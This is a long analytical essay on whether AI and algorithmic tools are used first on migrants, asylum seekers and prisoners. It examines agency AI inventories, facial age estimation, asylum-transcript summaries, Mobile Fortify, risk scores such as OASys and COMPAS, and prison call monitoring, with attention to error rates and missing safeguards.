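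The largest distortion may be at Health and Human Services, which listed more uses than any other department but called only two of them high-impact. Brookings counts 89 health and medical uses at the department. If all 89 had been labelled high-impact, Veterans Affairs' share of high-impact uses would fall from 48 to about 40 per cent. Veterans Affairs may therefore lead partly because it was more candid or cautious in labelling its own software.

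Finally, OMB asks agencies when a use began and who supplied the software, but not how many people it affects. Mobile Fortify, an app immigration officers use to check people's faces, has two entries, one for ICE and one for CBP, while a Veterans Affairs program that monitors computer networks for unusual behaviour has one. Many of the listed uses were not affecting anyone, since agencies described 1,479 of the 3,611 as not yet deployed and 314 as retired. Only 1,480 were in a pilot or in full use.

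### Fast growth at ICE, or better disclosure

ICE listed 51 AI uses in January 2026, almost twice as many as the year before, according to Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026). That increase may overstate how quickly ICE is adopting AI, because earlier public inventories may have been incomplete. Mackler reports that records advocates obtained in court show ICE operating about 42 AI tools in May 2024, when the public inventory listed only 23. If the internal and public lists count tools in the same way, the real increase from May 2024 to January 2026 was from 42 to 51, or about a fifth.

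Internal and public lists may well count systems differently. An internal list can include dormant tools. CBP's had about 75 systems, of which 62 were active, and its public page now lists about 60. Some of ICE's growth is real, since officers began using Mobile Fortify in May 2025, but the public lists don't show how much of the near doubling was new software and how much was software ICE was already using.

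NASA's reporting also changed. Its inventory went from 18 uses to 425 in one year, mostly because it began to list research projects. Estimates of growth in the whole inventory depend on the 2024 baseline. GovExec reports growth of 105 per cent from a baseline of 1,757 uses. Brookings reports 69 per cent, which fits the baseline of about 2,133 in ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* (2026).

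Inventories from agencies outside immigration have gaps as well. FedScoop reported in 2026 that the FBI has 139 approved uses of AI, more than double the number in its public inventory. Without the same two figures for Veterans Affairs or the tax authority, we can't tell whether enforcement agencies leave out more than others do.

Dates matter more than totals in working out which systems were deployed first, and Homeland Security has revised some of its dates and deployment stages. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared the January list with one from July. In January, ICE listed a high-impact translation tool for immigration interviews as not yet deployed. In July, it gave the start date as June 2025. ICE also moved a licence-plate reader that had been operational since September 2025 back to "pilot", a status that can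 exempt a system from the usual safeguards, and removed the information about its risks. A researcher who relied on the January list would have dated the translation tool's deployment at least seven months too late.

### Missing information about safeguards

The inventory is more useful when "first" means deployed without the safeguards that the rules require. Agencies must say whether they tested a high-impact system before deploying it, assessed its effects, arranged monitoring and gave people a way to appeal. Brookings found that more than 85 per cent of the deployed high-impact uses lacked some of this information, counting answers such as "in process" as missing. By AI Analytics' count, agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445 high-impact uses. They listed the process as in progress for 78 and not applicable for 34, and gave no answer for 317.

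An outsider cannot tell from a blank whether the agency ran the test or has an appeal process. OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed systems, and some of the 445 had not reached that stage.

The figures show a widespread failure to document safeguards, but they don't show that agencies document them less for people with weak recourse, such as migrants, than for patients. Friedler singled out Veterans Affairs, which described its protections for veterans in 2024 but published much less about them in 2025. She said the department might still be taking the same care without reporting it. Homeland Security, by contrast, had filled in most of its missing answers by July 2026, three months after the deadline for agencies to meet the requirements or stop using the systems.

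Completed forms are weak evidence. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, found the required information in Homeland Security's January inventory but did not establish whether the systems were accurate. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argue in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that the department has not met even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. Wilkinson reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) that a new provision lets the department's chief AI officer waive any requirement in its AI directive, including the bans on certain uses.

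### Britain's unofficial register

In Britain, the Public Law Project (2023), an access-to-justice charity, launched a register of 41 automated tools that public bodies used to make or inform decisions. At the time, the government's own transparency scheme covered six. The charity's register includes tools from the Home Office, the Department for Work and Pensions, police forces, regulators and local councils.

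By August 2024 the register had 55 tools. The charity rated 38 of them low for transparency, 16 medium and one high (Stuart, 2024, *Updated PLP resource on government's use of automatic decision making*). It said that 46 of the 55 (83.6 per cent) had come to light or become better understood only through freedom-of-information requests. That figure includes tools that people outside government already knew about vaguely, so the share discovered through requests could be much smaller. Public bodies had published assessments for 27 of the 55 tools, covering their effects on groups such as women, ethnic minorities and disabled people.

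The register is good evidence that British public bodies used dozens of tools without explaining them properly, but poor evidence about who gets new tools first. It exists to help lawyers, journalists and affected people challenge decisions, so its researchers had good reason to look hardest at benefits, policing and immigration. The total was already 55 in October 2023, ten months before Stuart's figures. The British state probably adopted new tools in that time, so the register probably grows when researchers have the time and documents to add to it.

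### The Oxford mapping of migration systems

Ozkul (2023), in *Automating Immigration and Asylum*, mapped the technologies that European immigration and asylum authorities used or were testing. Ozkul, who did the work at Oxford's Refugee Studies Centre, openly describes how hard this information is to get. She began with published documents and a questionnaire for researchers, lawyers and equality bodies. Three people answered it, and others said they knew of no new uses. She then asked the authorities of thirteen countries for interviews. Officials in Sweden, Norway and the Netherlands agreed, and one in Latvia replied in writing. Members of the European and German parliaments asked questions on her behalf, and she used freedom-of-information requests for Britain and Germany. None of the seven companies she approached gave her a formal interview, though two met her informally.

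The resulting map covers fourteen countries and includes ankle tags in Britain, phone searches in five countries, and Latvian speech recognition that helps people prepare to apply for citizenship. It separates tools in use from those that authorities were developing, had only tested or had abandoned, so readers can see failed projects, which is rare in lists of this kind.

The map partly reflects where Ozkul could get answers. Its longest entries are for Britain, where she could draw on information requests, and for the Netherlands and Norway, where officials spoke to her. She also chose the thirteen countries because an earlier official report mentioned such technologies there, so the map is a poor guide to how common they are across Europe. She does not claim that it is exhaustive, and says that the lack of transparency makes it impossible to measure how far each state uses each technology.

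Ozkul studied only migration and has no comparable figures for tax offices, hospitals or banks, so could not have calculated a preference ratio even with better access to immigration officials.

### How searching distorts the picture

Suppose a government uses 100 AI systems on migrants and 400 on everyone else, so 20 per cent of its systems are used on migrants. If campaigners and reporters find half of the systems used on migrants and a tenth of the others, their register will have 50 entries about migrants and 40 about other people, and migrants will account for 56 per cent of the entries. If secrecy at the border means they find only a fifth of the systems used on migrants, but two-fifths of the others, that share falls to 11 per cent. The register could therefore overstate or understate the share of the government's systems that are used on migrants.

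Both distortions plausibly affect the evidence. Advocacy groups sued for the immigration agencies' records, and the news site 404 Media exposed both ELITE and Mobile Fortify before they appeared in the inventory. Few reporters would spend months on a hospital's scheduling software. But Homeland Security's inspector general also found 66 uses, including ICE's facial recognition, that the department had at first left out of its mandatory reporting. Journalists also favor systems that went wrong, because a program that works well seldom makes a story. Official inventories tend to underrepresent those systems over time, because OMB lets agencies drop a retired system after listing it as retired once. ICE used Hurricane Score for seven years to rate immigrants' risk of absconding, but has now retired it and could leave it off the following inventory.

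### A dataset that would answer the question

A better study would start from decisions and then look for AI. Researchers would list the types of decision that can take away someone's liberty, income, legal status or life, in companies and armies as well as civilian agencies. The list would include refusing asylum, raising a prisoner's security level, stopping a benefit, freezing a bank account and choosing a bombing target. The researchers would then draw several hundred types at random, whether or not anyone had reported AI there.

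For each type of decision, researchers would record how many are made a year and how many people they affect. They would also record when software first influenced a decision, whether the same technique was already in use elsewhere, what safeguards were in place and whether the system was later withdrawn. Other researchers, who did not know which decisions used AI, would score the recourse people had before the software arrived. They would use that earlier point because a system can itself make decisions harder to contest, and a scandal can lead to better appeal rights.

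A strong pattern would be easy to see among 300 types of decision, half of them with weak recourse. Suppose that within five years agencies and companies had introduced AI into 30 per cent of the types with weak recourse and 15 per cent of the others, or 45 types against about 22. Chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The researchers would still have to compare decisions with similar stakes and caseloads before attributing the difference to recourse.

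Anyone compiling an inventory could also estimate how many systems it misses by comparing two searches. If a search of contracts found 40 systems and staff named 30 in interviews, with 20 appearing in both, then staff named half of the systems in the contracts. If they named half of all systems, there would be about 60. The true number would probably be higher, because well-known systems are likely to turn up in both searches and secret ones in neither.

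Military systems would be the hardest to cover, since researchers would need access to classified records or an inspector willing to publish totals. For civilian agencies, the U.S. Office of Management and Budget already collects each system's start date and asks about appeals. It could also collect the number of people each system affects and keep retired systems in the inventory permanently.

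## Migrants and asylum seekers

Even without a complete dataset, documents on seven systems in Europe and the United States show roughly who encountered each one first. In most cases, shoppers, airline passengers, students or office workers had encountered the technique before migrants and asylum seekers did, and they usually had much less to lose.

None of the seven decides an asylum claim by itself, and Ozkul found no European country that had automated asylum decisions. Norway, and to some extent Sweden, processed residence and citizenship applications automatically. Elsewhere, authorities used software to produce evidence, such as a report on an applicant's phone or dialect. Such a report cannot be the reason for a refusal, but Ozkul warns that caseworkers may rely on it too heavily. The agencies mainly offer the reassurance that a human makes the final decision, but this helps applicants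 only if that person can tell when the software is wrong.

### Dialects and lie detection

More than a million people applied for asylum in Germany in 2015 and 2016, many of them without papers. The authorities had reason to worry about false claims. In April 2017 police arrested a German army officer who had registered as a Syrian refugee and received protection, although he barely spoke Arabic.

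Germany uses software to identify asylum seekers' dialects, according to Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*. The applicant describes a picture over the telephone for about two minutes. The software compares the recording with samples of known dialects and gives each dialect a percentage. The caseworker can then compare the results with the applicant's account of where they grew up. German officials put the error rate at around 20 per cent soon after the launch and at around 15 per cent later.

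When the software contradicts an applicant's claim, the strength of that evidence depends on how many applicants are lying. Suppose a thousand people say they are Syrian, 900 of them truthfully, and the software is wrong about 15 per cent of both groups. It will contradict 135 people who are telling the truth and 85 who are lying, so most of the people it contradicts are truthful. If half the thousand were lying, it would contradict 75 truthful people and 425 liars, and a contradiction would be fairly good evidence of a false claim. A caseworker who sees only the percentages for one applicant can't tell which case applies.

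Linguists had analysed asylum seekers' speech by ear since the 1990s, so the question and the stakes were not new. The automated technique was new, and no other authority is known to have used it earlier for decisions this serious, so asylum seekers were probably the first to face it in such decisions. Turkey also tested speech and dialect recognition, but Ozkul reports that it never used the system because the results were too inaccurate.

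Campaigners often cite iBorderCtrl, an EU-funded research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, as a lie detector for migrants. An animated border guard questioned travellers through a webcam while software scored small facial movements for signs of deceit. In an early laboratory test on 32 people, the software was right about three-quarters of the time. If that rate held at a border where one traveller in a hundred lied, the software would flag about 250 of every thousand travellers, of whom only seven or eight would be lying. When a reporter for The Intercept tried the system in 2019, it classed four of her 16 truthful answers as false.

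The project tested the system on volunteers in Hungary, Latvia and Greece, and the result did not decide whether anyone could cross a border. It is therefore weak evidence that governments deploy lie detectors on migrants first. It is better evidence of secrecy, because when Patrick Breyer, then a member of the European Parliament, sued for the project's documents, the EU's highest court allowed the research agency in 2023 to keep withholding many of them to protect commercial interests.

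### Age estimation, from the checkout to the border

Facial age estimation has been used on consumers for much longer. Websites use it to keep children away from adult content, and some British shops and bars have tried it on customers buying alcohol. The software converts a photograph into numbers and estimates the person's age from patterns in the faces of people whose ages are known. According to the Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), even the best systems have an error of about 2.5 years around ages 16 to 18.

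Retailers can tolerate that because they set a "challenge age", commonly 25, and ask anyone who appears younger for identification. A 22-year-old whom the software estimates to be 20 can show a driving licence, but an asylum seeker whose age is in dispute usually has no document to show. The retail trials are also weak evidence of how well the software would handle the harder task at the border. Human Rights Watch's *UK Plans AI Experiment on Children Seeking Asylum* notes that companies tested whether customers looked under 25, which doesn't require software to distinguish a 17-year-old from a 19-year-old.

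In July 2025 the Home Office announced that it hoped to use age estimation technology in age assessments during 2026, if further tests went well. It bought software from Cognitec, a German company, in May 2026, and now plans to start using it at the border in 2027. No other government appears to use age estimation on asylum seekers, according to Human Rights Watch's *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees*. The technique was used on shoppers first, but if the plan goes ahead, asylum seekers will be the first people to face it when the stakes are grave.

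Some adults claim to be children, and placing them in schools or children's homes can put children at risk. Officers often have to judge age when many people have just arrived in small boats. *Asylum* (Hanson, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, described facial estimation as much quicker and far cheaper than bone X-rays or MRI scans. It also avoids exposing children to radiation from X-rays.

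Officials' age decisions are often wrong. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites an official inspection of 100 initial age decisions. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people in the sample whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. These 29 are unlikely to be typical, because a case reaches a local authority only if somebody doubts the first decision. But children's charities counted at least 326 children whom officials had wrongly assessed as adults in the second half of 2025, so software would not need to be very good to improve on some of these judgements.

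The Home Office's own tests give little reason to expect facial age estimation to be accurate for young asylum seekers. Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm* draws on a leaked internal report from April 2025, which the department had refused to release under freedom-of-information law. Officials tested seven algorithms on about 2.5 million images, mostly photographs from visas and residence permits. The best algorithm estimated that the average 17-year-old was over 18. Its average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups, and for girls from the region it was 4.6 years. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

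Most of the test photographs were taken in better conditions than those at the border. The test set included about 500 people photographed on first encounter, and Lighthouse Reports says the internal report rated these pictures as routinely worse than later ones of the same people. Officials could not tell whether the poor age estimates came from the pictures or from the effects of the journey on people's faces. Lighthouse also analysed American government test data on Cognitec's software, which classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults from good photographs taken at immigration offices, and more than two-thirds from webcam pictures taken at the border.

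Both sets of figures are for a cut-off of 18, and the Home Office may choose a higher one. That would protect more children overall, but it would also lead to more adults being treated as children and widen the relative gap between groups. With a cut-off of 18, Cognitec's software is more than twice as likely to misclassify a 16-year-old as an adult if the child is from West Africa rather than Eastern Europe. With a cut-off of 24, it is more than ten times as likely. In an invented example, the error rate might fall from 55 to 6 per cent for West African children and from 24 to 0.5 per cent for Eastern European children. West African children would gain most in absolute terms, but nearly all the remaining mistakes would be about them.

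The Home Office says the software's age estimate lets officers test their own judgement. For that to work, the software's mistakes have to differ from the officers'. Officers would not use the software on somebody they already accept as a child, so the children it assesses would be those who look older than they are. Because it also judges by faces, it will probably misjudge many of the same children, and an officer may become more confident in the original error. To find out whether the estimate helps, the Home Office would have to compare officers who see it with officers who don't, and check both groups' decisions against ages established later. Testing the software on photographs of people whose ages are known would not show this.

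The Home Office has asked the National Physical Laboratory to review its tests independently. It has also dissolved its scientific committee on age estimation; a spokesperson said the work needed different expertise. Tim Cole, a medical statistician and former member of the committee, called the scans "hideously inaccurate" in WIRED's *The UK Will Scan Asylum-Seekers’ Faces for Age Checks*. As of October 2026, the Home Office had not published its assessments of the plan's effects, according to Foxglove's campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood* (2026).

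A child whom two officers judge to be clearly an adult cannot appeal and can only seek judicial review. When the Supreme Court upheld the current age policy in 2021, it reasoned that people should challenge mistakes case by case. Jha points out that the officers' decision usually comes before the young person has seen a lawyer.

### Summaries for asylum caseworkers

Britain had 90,686 asylum cases waiting for a first decision at the end of 2024, and a single interview transcript can run to more than 50 pages. The Home Office has given caseworkers two tools built on language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other answers questions about conditions in the applicant's country. Office workers had been using chatbots to summarise documents and answer questions since 2022 or 2023.

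The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes in unusual detail the pilots that ran from May to December 2024.

| | Interview summaries | Country policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
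| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

Reviewers checked a sample of the decisions and found that their quality was about the same with and without the tools. This is better evidence than most agencies publish, because the pilots had a comparison group and the department reported unflattering results. The department also said that the pilots were small and the units were not representative.

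But in the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. The comparison of decision quality therefore covers only summaries that had passed this check. If the department drops the check, caseworkers will also see summaries like those the specialists removed. At the pilot's error rate, a backlog the size of the one in 2024 would produce about 8,000 of them.

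The samples were also too small to rule out a worrying effect. Reviewers checked only some of the 429 logged cases. Even if they had checked them all, a difference between, say, 10 per cent poor decisions without the summaries and 16 per cent with them could easily have been due to chance. The opinion survey was smaller still, with 26 replies, so the 23 per cent of users who lacked full confidence in the summaries were six people.

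Caseworkers got the policy search in July 2025 and the summaries on 27 April 2026. The next day, a minister told Parliament that caseworkers must still read all the evidence, that quality checks continue, and that staff can report errors in the policy search to a dedicated inbox (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*). A similar arrangement for the summaries was still being set out. A week earlier, when an MP asked about error rates, the minister had cited the figures from 2024 (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

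In the pilot, the summary tool cut the time for reviewing a transcript by about a third, from roughly 72 minutes to 49. Caseworkers who read the whole transcript carefully should catch most of the bad summaries, but it is hard to see how they would save that much time. Some of the time saved could be harmless, since a summary helps someone return to a case after a few weeks, but some may come from caseworkers reading less of the transcript. Alsherif and Deen (2026) say in *AI in Asylum Decisions* that caseworkers do not have to check the output against the original, so how well it is checked depends on each caseworker.

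The applicant would often be the best person to notice that a summary omits something, such as an arrest. But according to Alsherif and Deen, applicants do not learn that caseworkers used AI and cannot see or correct the summary. The Home Office says it completed equality assessments for both tools, but it has not published them. It also told Parliament that it had not followed the government's own AI guidance, citing the timing of the pilots. In June 2026 the information regulator ruled that the department could withhold further material about the pilot evaluation (ICO, *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)*, 2026).

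A legal opinion for the Open Rights Group, which EIN summarised in March 2026, argues that both tools do more than organise the file because they create new text for the decision-maker to consider. The group hopes that applicants will use this argument to challenge refusals, though they would first have to find out that a tool was involved. Both tools use GPT-4o, a 2024 model that newer ones have far surpassed. A better model may make fewer errors, but switching to one would mean measuring the error rate again.

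It is unclear whether asylum seekers were the first people who could be seriously harmed by errors in AI summaries. Hospitals were trying AI summaries of medical notes at about the same time, and a summary that omits an allergy can lead to a patient's death.

### Face matching on American streets

Mobile Fortify, the face-scanning app that American immigration officers use, grew out of a system for checking travellers. Customs and Border Protection photographs passengers at airports and compares them with passport and visa photos. The app sends a photo of somebody on the street to the same matching service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints and search a second database, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

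Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. If a stored face is close enough, the system returns it as a possible match. The more faces are stored, the more likely a false match becomes. Suppose the chance of confusing any two strangers is one in a million. Someone who isn't on a flight's list of 200 passengers would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of matching somebody who is. In a database of 100 million other people, the same person would match about a hundred. Operators can require closer matches, but the system then misses more of the people who are in the database, especially when the photograph is poor.

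Officers on the street photograph people in whatever light there is, whereas airport passengers look into a fixed camera and carry a passport. The department's databases hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). The order of the checks adds to the risk of a wrong match going uncorrected. The app offers a fingerprint check, which is more reliable, when the face search finds no match, so a wrong match can end the search before the officer takes fingerprints.

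One such case reached a federal court in Oregon. During an arrest in late 2025, an officer scanned a woman's face with ICE's facial recognition app. The app returned a "similar person", but the officer was not sure it was her, and a second scan returned somebody else. 404 Media's *ICE's Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* reports that both names were wrong. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, noted that only fingerprints would have established who the woman was, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. In February 2026 he barred ICE from making warrantless arrests in Oregon without first assessing whether the person was likely to escape, but his order did not stop ICE from using the app.

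A second ruling affects whom officers can scan. In October 2026, a judge in Los Angeles barred immigration agents from stopping people in seven counties merely because they look Latino (Matthews, 2026, *Judge blocks ICE racial profiling stops in California*). The government has appealed.

ICE defends the app by saying that officers often meet people whose identity they don't know. A correct match on the spot could spare a citizen or legal resident a trip to a detention centre for fingerprinting. But EPIC (2025), a privacy group writing with 24 other organisations, cites reports that ICE officers may treat a match as definitive proof of immigration status even when other evidence contradicts it. CBP, which built the app, checks a traveller's documents when there is a problem with a match.

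In January 2026, eight months after officers began using the app, ICE was still working on its impact assessment and had no finished monitoring plan, fail-safe or appeal process, according to FedScoop. By February officers had used the app about 100,000 times. Privacy officials had decided that existing assessments were sufficient, but EPIC objects that the main one covered people ICE was already investigating, while officers can scan anyone they meet. People cannot refuse a scan, and the government keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of citizens.

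Travellers were therefore the first to be subjected to this technique. Immigrants were not the first to face serious consequences from face recognition either, since police had used it to arrest suspects years before Mobile Fortify. But immigrants, and the citizens whom officers scan alongside them, seem to have been the first to face it without certain safeguards. EPIC knew of no other American law enforcement agency with a policy of treating a face match as final. ICE has since made a version of the app available to local police.

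### Risk scores and fraud flags

From February 2019, ICE used the Hurricane Score to rate people living in the community during their immigration cases. A score of five meant the highest risk of absconding. Immigrants were not the first people to face such scores or such high stakes. Courts had used comparable scores on criminal defendants for years, with grave consequences. But a defendant normally has a lawyer who can challenge the score. In 2016, Wisconsin's supreme court allowed judges to consider one such score at sentencing only if they also received written warnings about its limits.

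Scores of this kind can rise because of the supervision they lead to. Suppose a man and a woman each miss one appointment in ten, but he reports monthly and she reports weekly because an officer thinks she is a higher risk. After a year, he has missed about one appointment and she has missed about five. If the model counts missed appointments without adjusting for how many were scheduled, her score rises, the officer supervises her even more closely, and the new violations seem to confirm the original judgement. It is unknown whether this happened with the Hurricane Score. To find out, ICE would need to compare people who had the same score but different levels of supervision.

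ICE retired the score between January and July 2026. Valerie Wirtschafter, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told FedScoop she guessed that it had not helped the agency as intended. If she is right, ICE took about seven years to conclude this.

Two European immigration systems lasted nearly as long. The Home Office used an algorithm to sort visitor visa applications from 2015 until 2020, when a legal challenge by campaigners ended it. From 2014 to 2021, the Dutch immigration service scored companies that wanted to sponsor skilled migrants, using data that included the ethnic composition of their boards. Those companies could afford lawyers, yet the system ran for seven years. This is slight evidence that people's limited ability to challenge such systems does not alone explain why they are corrected slowly.

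Asylum Text Analytics, the USCIS tool that flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny, searches applicants' written accounts for passages that resemble those in other applications. Schools and universities have used similar software on students' essays since around 2000. The agency's purpose is reasonable, because some preparers sell the same invented story to many clients. But honest applicants' accounts may also match because they shared a translator or fled the same attack. A flagged student can usually see the matching text and explain it, but an asylum seeker gets no notice of the flag. Mackler's account of the released records gives no error rate. Asylum seekers appear to have been the first people to face such software when the stakes were grave, and they faced it with safeguards missing, since the privacy assessment was still unapproved when the tool was rolled out nationally.

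| System | Earlier use elsewhere | First grave use | Safeguards in place | How migrants came first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German dialect recognition | None known in official decisions | Asylum seekers, 2017 | Caseworker decides; the report alone cannot justify refusal | Technique and stakes |
| iBorderCtrl | Laboratory volunteers | None; the trial ended in 2019 | Volunteers only; no effect on entry | They did not |
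| UK facial age estimation | Websites, shops and bars | Asylum seekers, planned for 2027 | Officer decides; outside review under way; no appeal | Stakes, if the plan goes ahead |
| UK summaries and policy search | Office workers | Unclear; asylum pilots began in 2024 | Caseworker must read all evidence; applicants not told | Possibly stakes |
| Mobile Fortify | Airport passengers | Police suspects, with earlier face recognition | Impact assessment and appeal process unfinished eight months after launch | Missing safeguards |
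| Hurricane Score | Criminal defendants | Criminal defendants, with earlier scores | Federal high-impact rules in its last years | Possibly missing safeguards |
| Asylum Text Analytics | Students | Asylum seekers, by 2023 | Officers need permission to raise a flag; applicants not told | Stakes and missing safeguards |

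## Prisoners and welfare claimants

The case that a new technique was used on them first is stronger for prisoners than for migrants. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had released on parole. He compared 21 facts about each man, such as his offence and work record, with whether he had broken the terms of his parole, and gave him a point for each fact associated with keeping to them. Illinois was using predictions of this kind in parole decisions by the 1930s, some twenty years before American lenders could buy a credit score.

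### Reoffending scores

Between 2001 and 2005, prisons and probation offices in England and Wales introduced the Offender Assessment System (OASys), a distant descendant of Burgess's method. Staff completed 9,420 assessments in one week of January 2025, according to Statewatch's *UK*, an article based on official figures. The scores influence bail, sentencing, the type of prison someone goes to and the courses they can take there.

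The main score estimates the chance of another conviction or caution within two years. Government statisticians built it by searching police records to see which of a group of offenders from early 2002 had reoffended. They then weighted five facts by how closely each was associated with reoffending: sex, type of offence, number of earlier sanctions, age at the first sanction and age at the latest conviction. The formula adds up the weights and converts the total into a probability. Nothing a prisoner does during his sentence changes these facts. A separate score for violence also counts staff's judgements about matters such as his housing, temper and attitudes.

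Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, tested the scores on 81,258 people who began supervision in the community in late 2018. About 45 per cent reoffended within two years, roughly four percentage points less than the main score had predicted. Given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, the score ranked the reoffender higher about 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The technical appendix, the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), gives results by ethnic group for people with a full assessment.

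| Group | Any violence: predicted | Any violence: actual | Pairs ranked correctly | Serious violence: predicted | Serious violence: actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 37.9% | 37.8% | 71% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Black | 37.0% | 35.1% | 68% | 2.1% | 3.6% |
| Asian | 30.4% | 29.3% | 73% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Mixed | 40.7% | 40.7% | 69% | 2.4% | 4.0% |

The general violence score ranks Black people less reliably than white people and overstates their risk by about two points. But the score for the most serious violence understates their risk relative to white people's. It gave both groups the same average risk, although the recorded rate was 70 per cent higher among Black people. All the recorded figures count convictions and cautions, so if the police catch a larger share of Black offenders, the figures exaggerate any difference in behaviour by an amount that can't be worked out from the ministry's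 data.

The scores were least accurate for sexual offences. Among men with a history of such offences, the odds of a new contact offence were at least twice what the score predicted. The ministry commissioned a further study of this fault and published it the same year.

Another fault went uncorrected for much longer. People become less likely to reoffend with each month they stay out of trouble, but the old general score ignored this. By 2009 the ministry's statisticians had built a new one that accounts for it, which the prison and probation service never introduced because of pressure on resources. When Craik and colleagues applied the old score to everyone on probation in June 2018, it overstated the risk by 13 to 17 points for people it rated medium, high or very high. Staff normally calculate the score at the start of supervision, when the error is much smaller. Even so, this history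 fits badly with Doctorow's account, in which early use gradually removes a technology's faults. The old score still worked well enough for the staff who used it, and nobody had to replace it.

Even a good formula produces wrong results when the facts entered are wrong. Prisoners told Statewatch that their assessments listed offences they hadn't committed or details that belonged to a co-defendant. One man who challenged his score said staff then accused him of "offence paralleling behaviour", meaning conduct that resembles the original crime. These few accounts don't show how common such mistakes are. Researchers can now apply for data on assessments from 2011 to 2023, with more than 1,100 variables, according to ADR UK's *New assessment data to give insights into complex needs of offenders*. However, they would have to compare the entries with court files to find the mistakes.

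A small group of staff in four probation regions was testing a successor to OASys in October 2025, a minister said in Parallel Parliament's *Administration of Justice* (2025). The part that produces sentence plans went into national use in April 2026, along with three other digital services. The UK government's progress page, *Prisons and probation*, lists strong uptake and "no reported incidents" for all four. Officials seem to be treating the lack of reported incidents as a sign of success, although a sentence plan is not a risk score and staff may have had good reasons to be satisfied. OASys was still the main risk assessment in August 2026, judging by a contract notice, D3 Tenders' *Assess Risk, Needs & Strengths (ARNS) Project*.

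The best-known American risk score is COMPAS, a commercial product that courts, prisons and parole boards have used. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined its scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Among those who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45 per cent of Black defendants as medium or high risk, compared with 23 per cent of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28 per cent of Black defendants as low risk, compared with 48 per cent of white defendants. The company that makes COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending whatever the defendant's race.

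Both can be right. Suppose 60 per cent of people with a high score reoffend and 20 per cent of people with a low one, in every group. In a group where half of all people reoffend, three-quarters must have high scores, and 60 per cent of those who don't reoffend will have been rated high. In a group where 30 per cent reoffend, only a quarter have high scores, and 14 per cent of those who don't reoffend will have been rated high. No adjustment to an imperfect score can equalise both measures across groups while their recorded reoffending rates differ.

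Prisoners can also find it hard to dispute a COMPAS score. In 2016 New York's parole board turned down Glenn Rodríguez, who had an almost spotless prison record but a high COMPAS score. He compared forms with other prisoners and worked out that staff had answered one question about him wrongly. The formula was a trade secret, so he couldn't show how much the answer had affected his score.

The Ministry of Justice justifies scores by arguing that officers left to themselves judge similar people differently. The argument is reasonable, although COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, doesn't strengthen it much. In a 2018 experiment, groups of untrained volunteers who read a few facts about each defendant predicted reoffending correctly 67 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent for COMPAS. Still, the ministry can publish a score's errors by ethnic group, and nobody has those figures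 for each probation officer.

### Analysis of prisoners' phone calls

Securus, which runs phone services for American prisons and jails, has trained AI models on its recordings of prisoners' calls. Its president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that the company had trained one model on seven years of calls from Texas prisons and was piloting such tools on live conversations. The software flags passages for human investigators. Prison Phone Justice's *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring* quotes Elder as saying the aim was to detect when crimes "are being thought about or contemplated".

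Prisoners hear a notice that the phone company Securus records their calls, but they probably don't know that it may use the recordings to train a model. They can avoid this only by not phoning home. Bianca Tylek, who runs the campaign group Worth Rises, points out that the company charges prisoners for the calls while it collects the data.

Other products identify who is speaking. In July 2026 LEO Technologies began selling one that catches prisoners who use someone else's phone code, according to The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call*. Prisoners trade and steal these codes, and investigators use call monitoring to find people who threaten witnesses or harass victims of domestic violence. LEO promises that qualified staff will review every finding, but such a review may involve little. Reporters from The Appeal watched a Texas sergeant go through calls flagged by an older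 Securus product, which rated its matches at 83, 79, 55 and 45 per cent. He agreed that defence lawyers could challenge such evidence, then sent the recordings to prosecutors. Many of the people whose voices American jails have stored were awaiting trial.

No independent evaluation of the Securus model seems to exist. Elder said the company's monitoring had helped disrupt trafficking and gang activity, but the company did not give MIT Technology Review any example of a case the new models had uncovered. Investigators can learn how many flags are false by listening to the flagged calls, but to find out what the software misses, someone would also have to listen to a random sample of the calls it did not flag.

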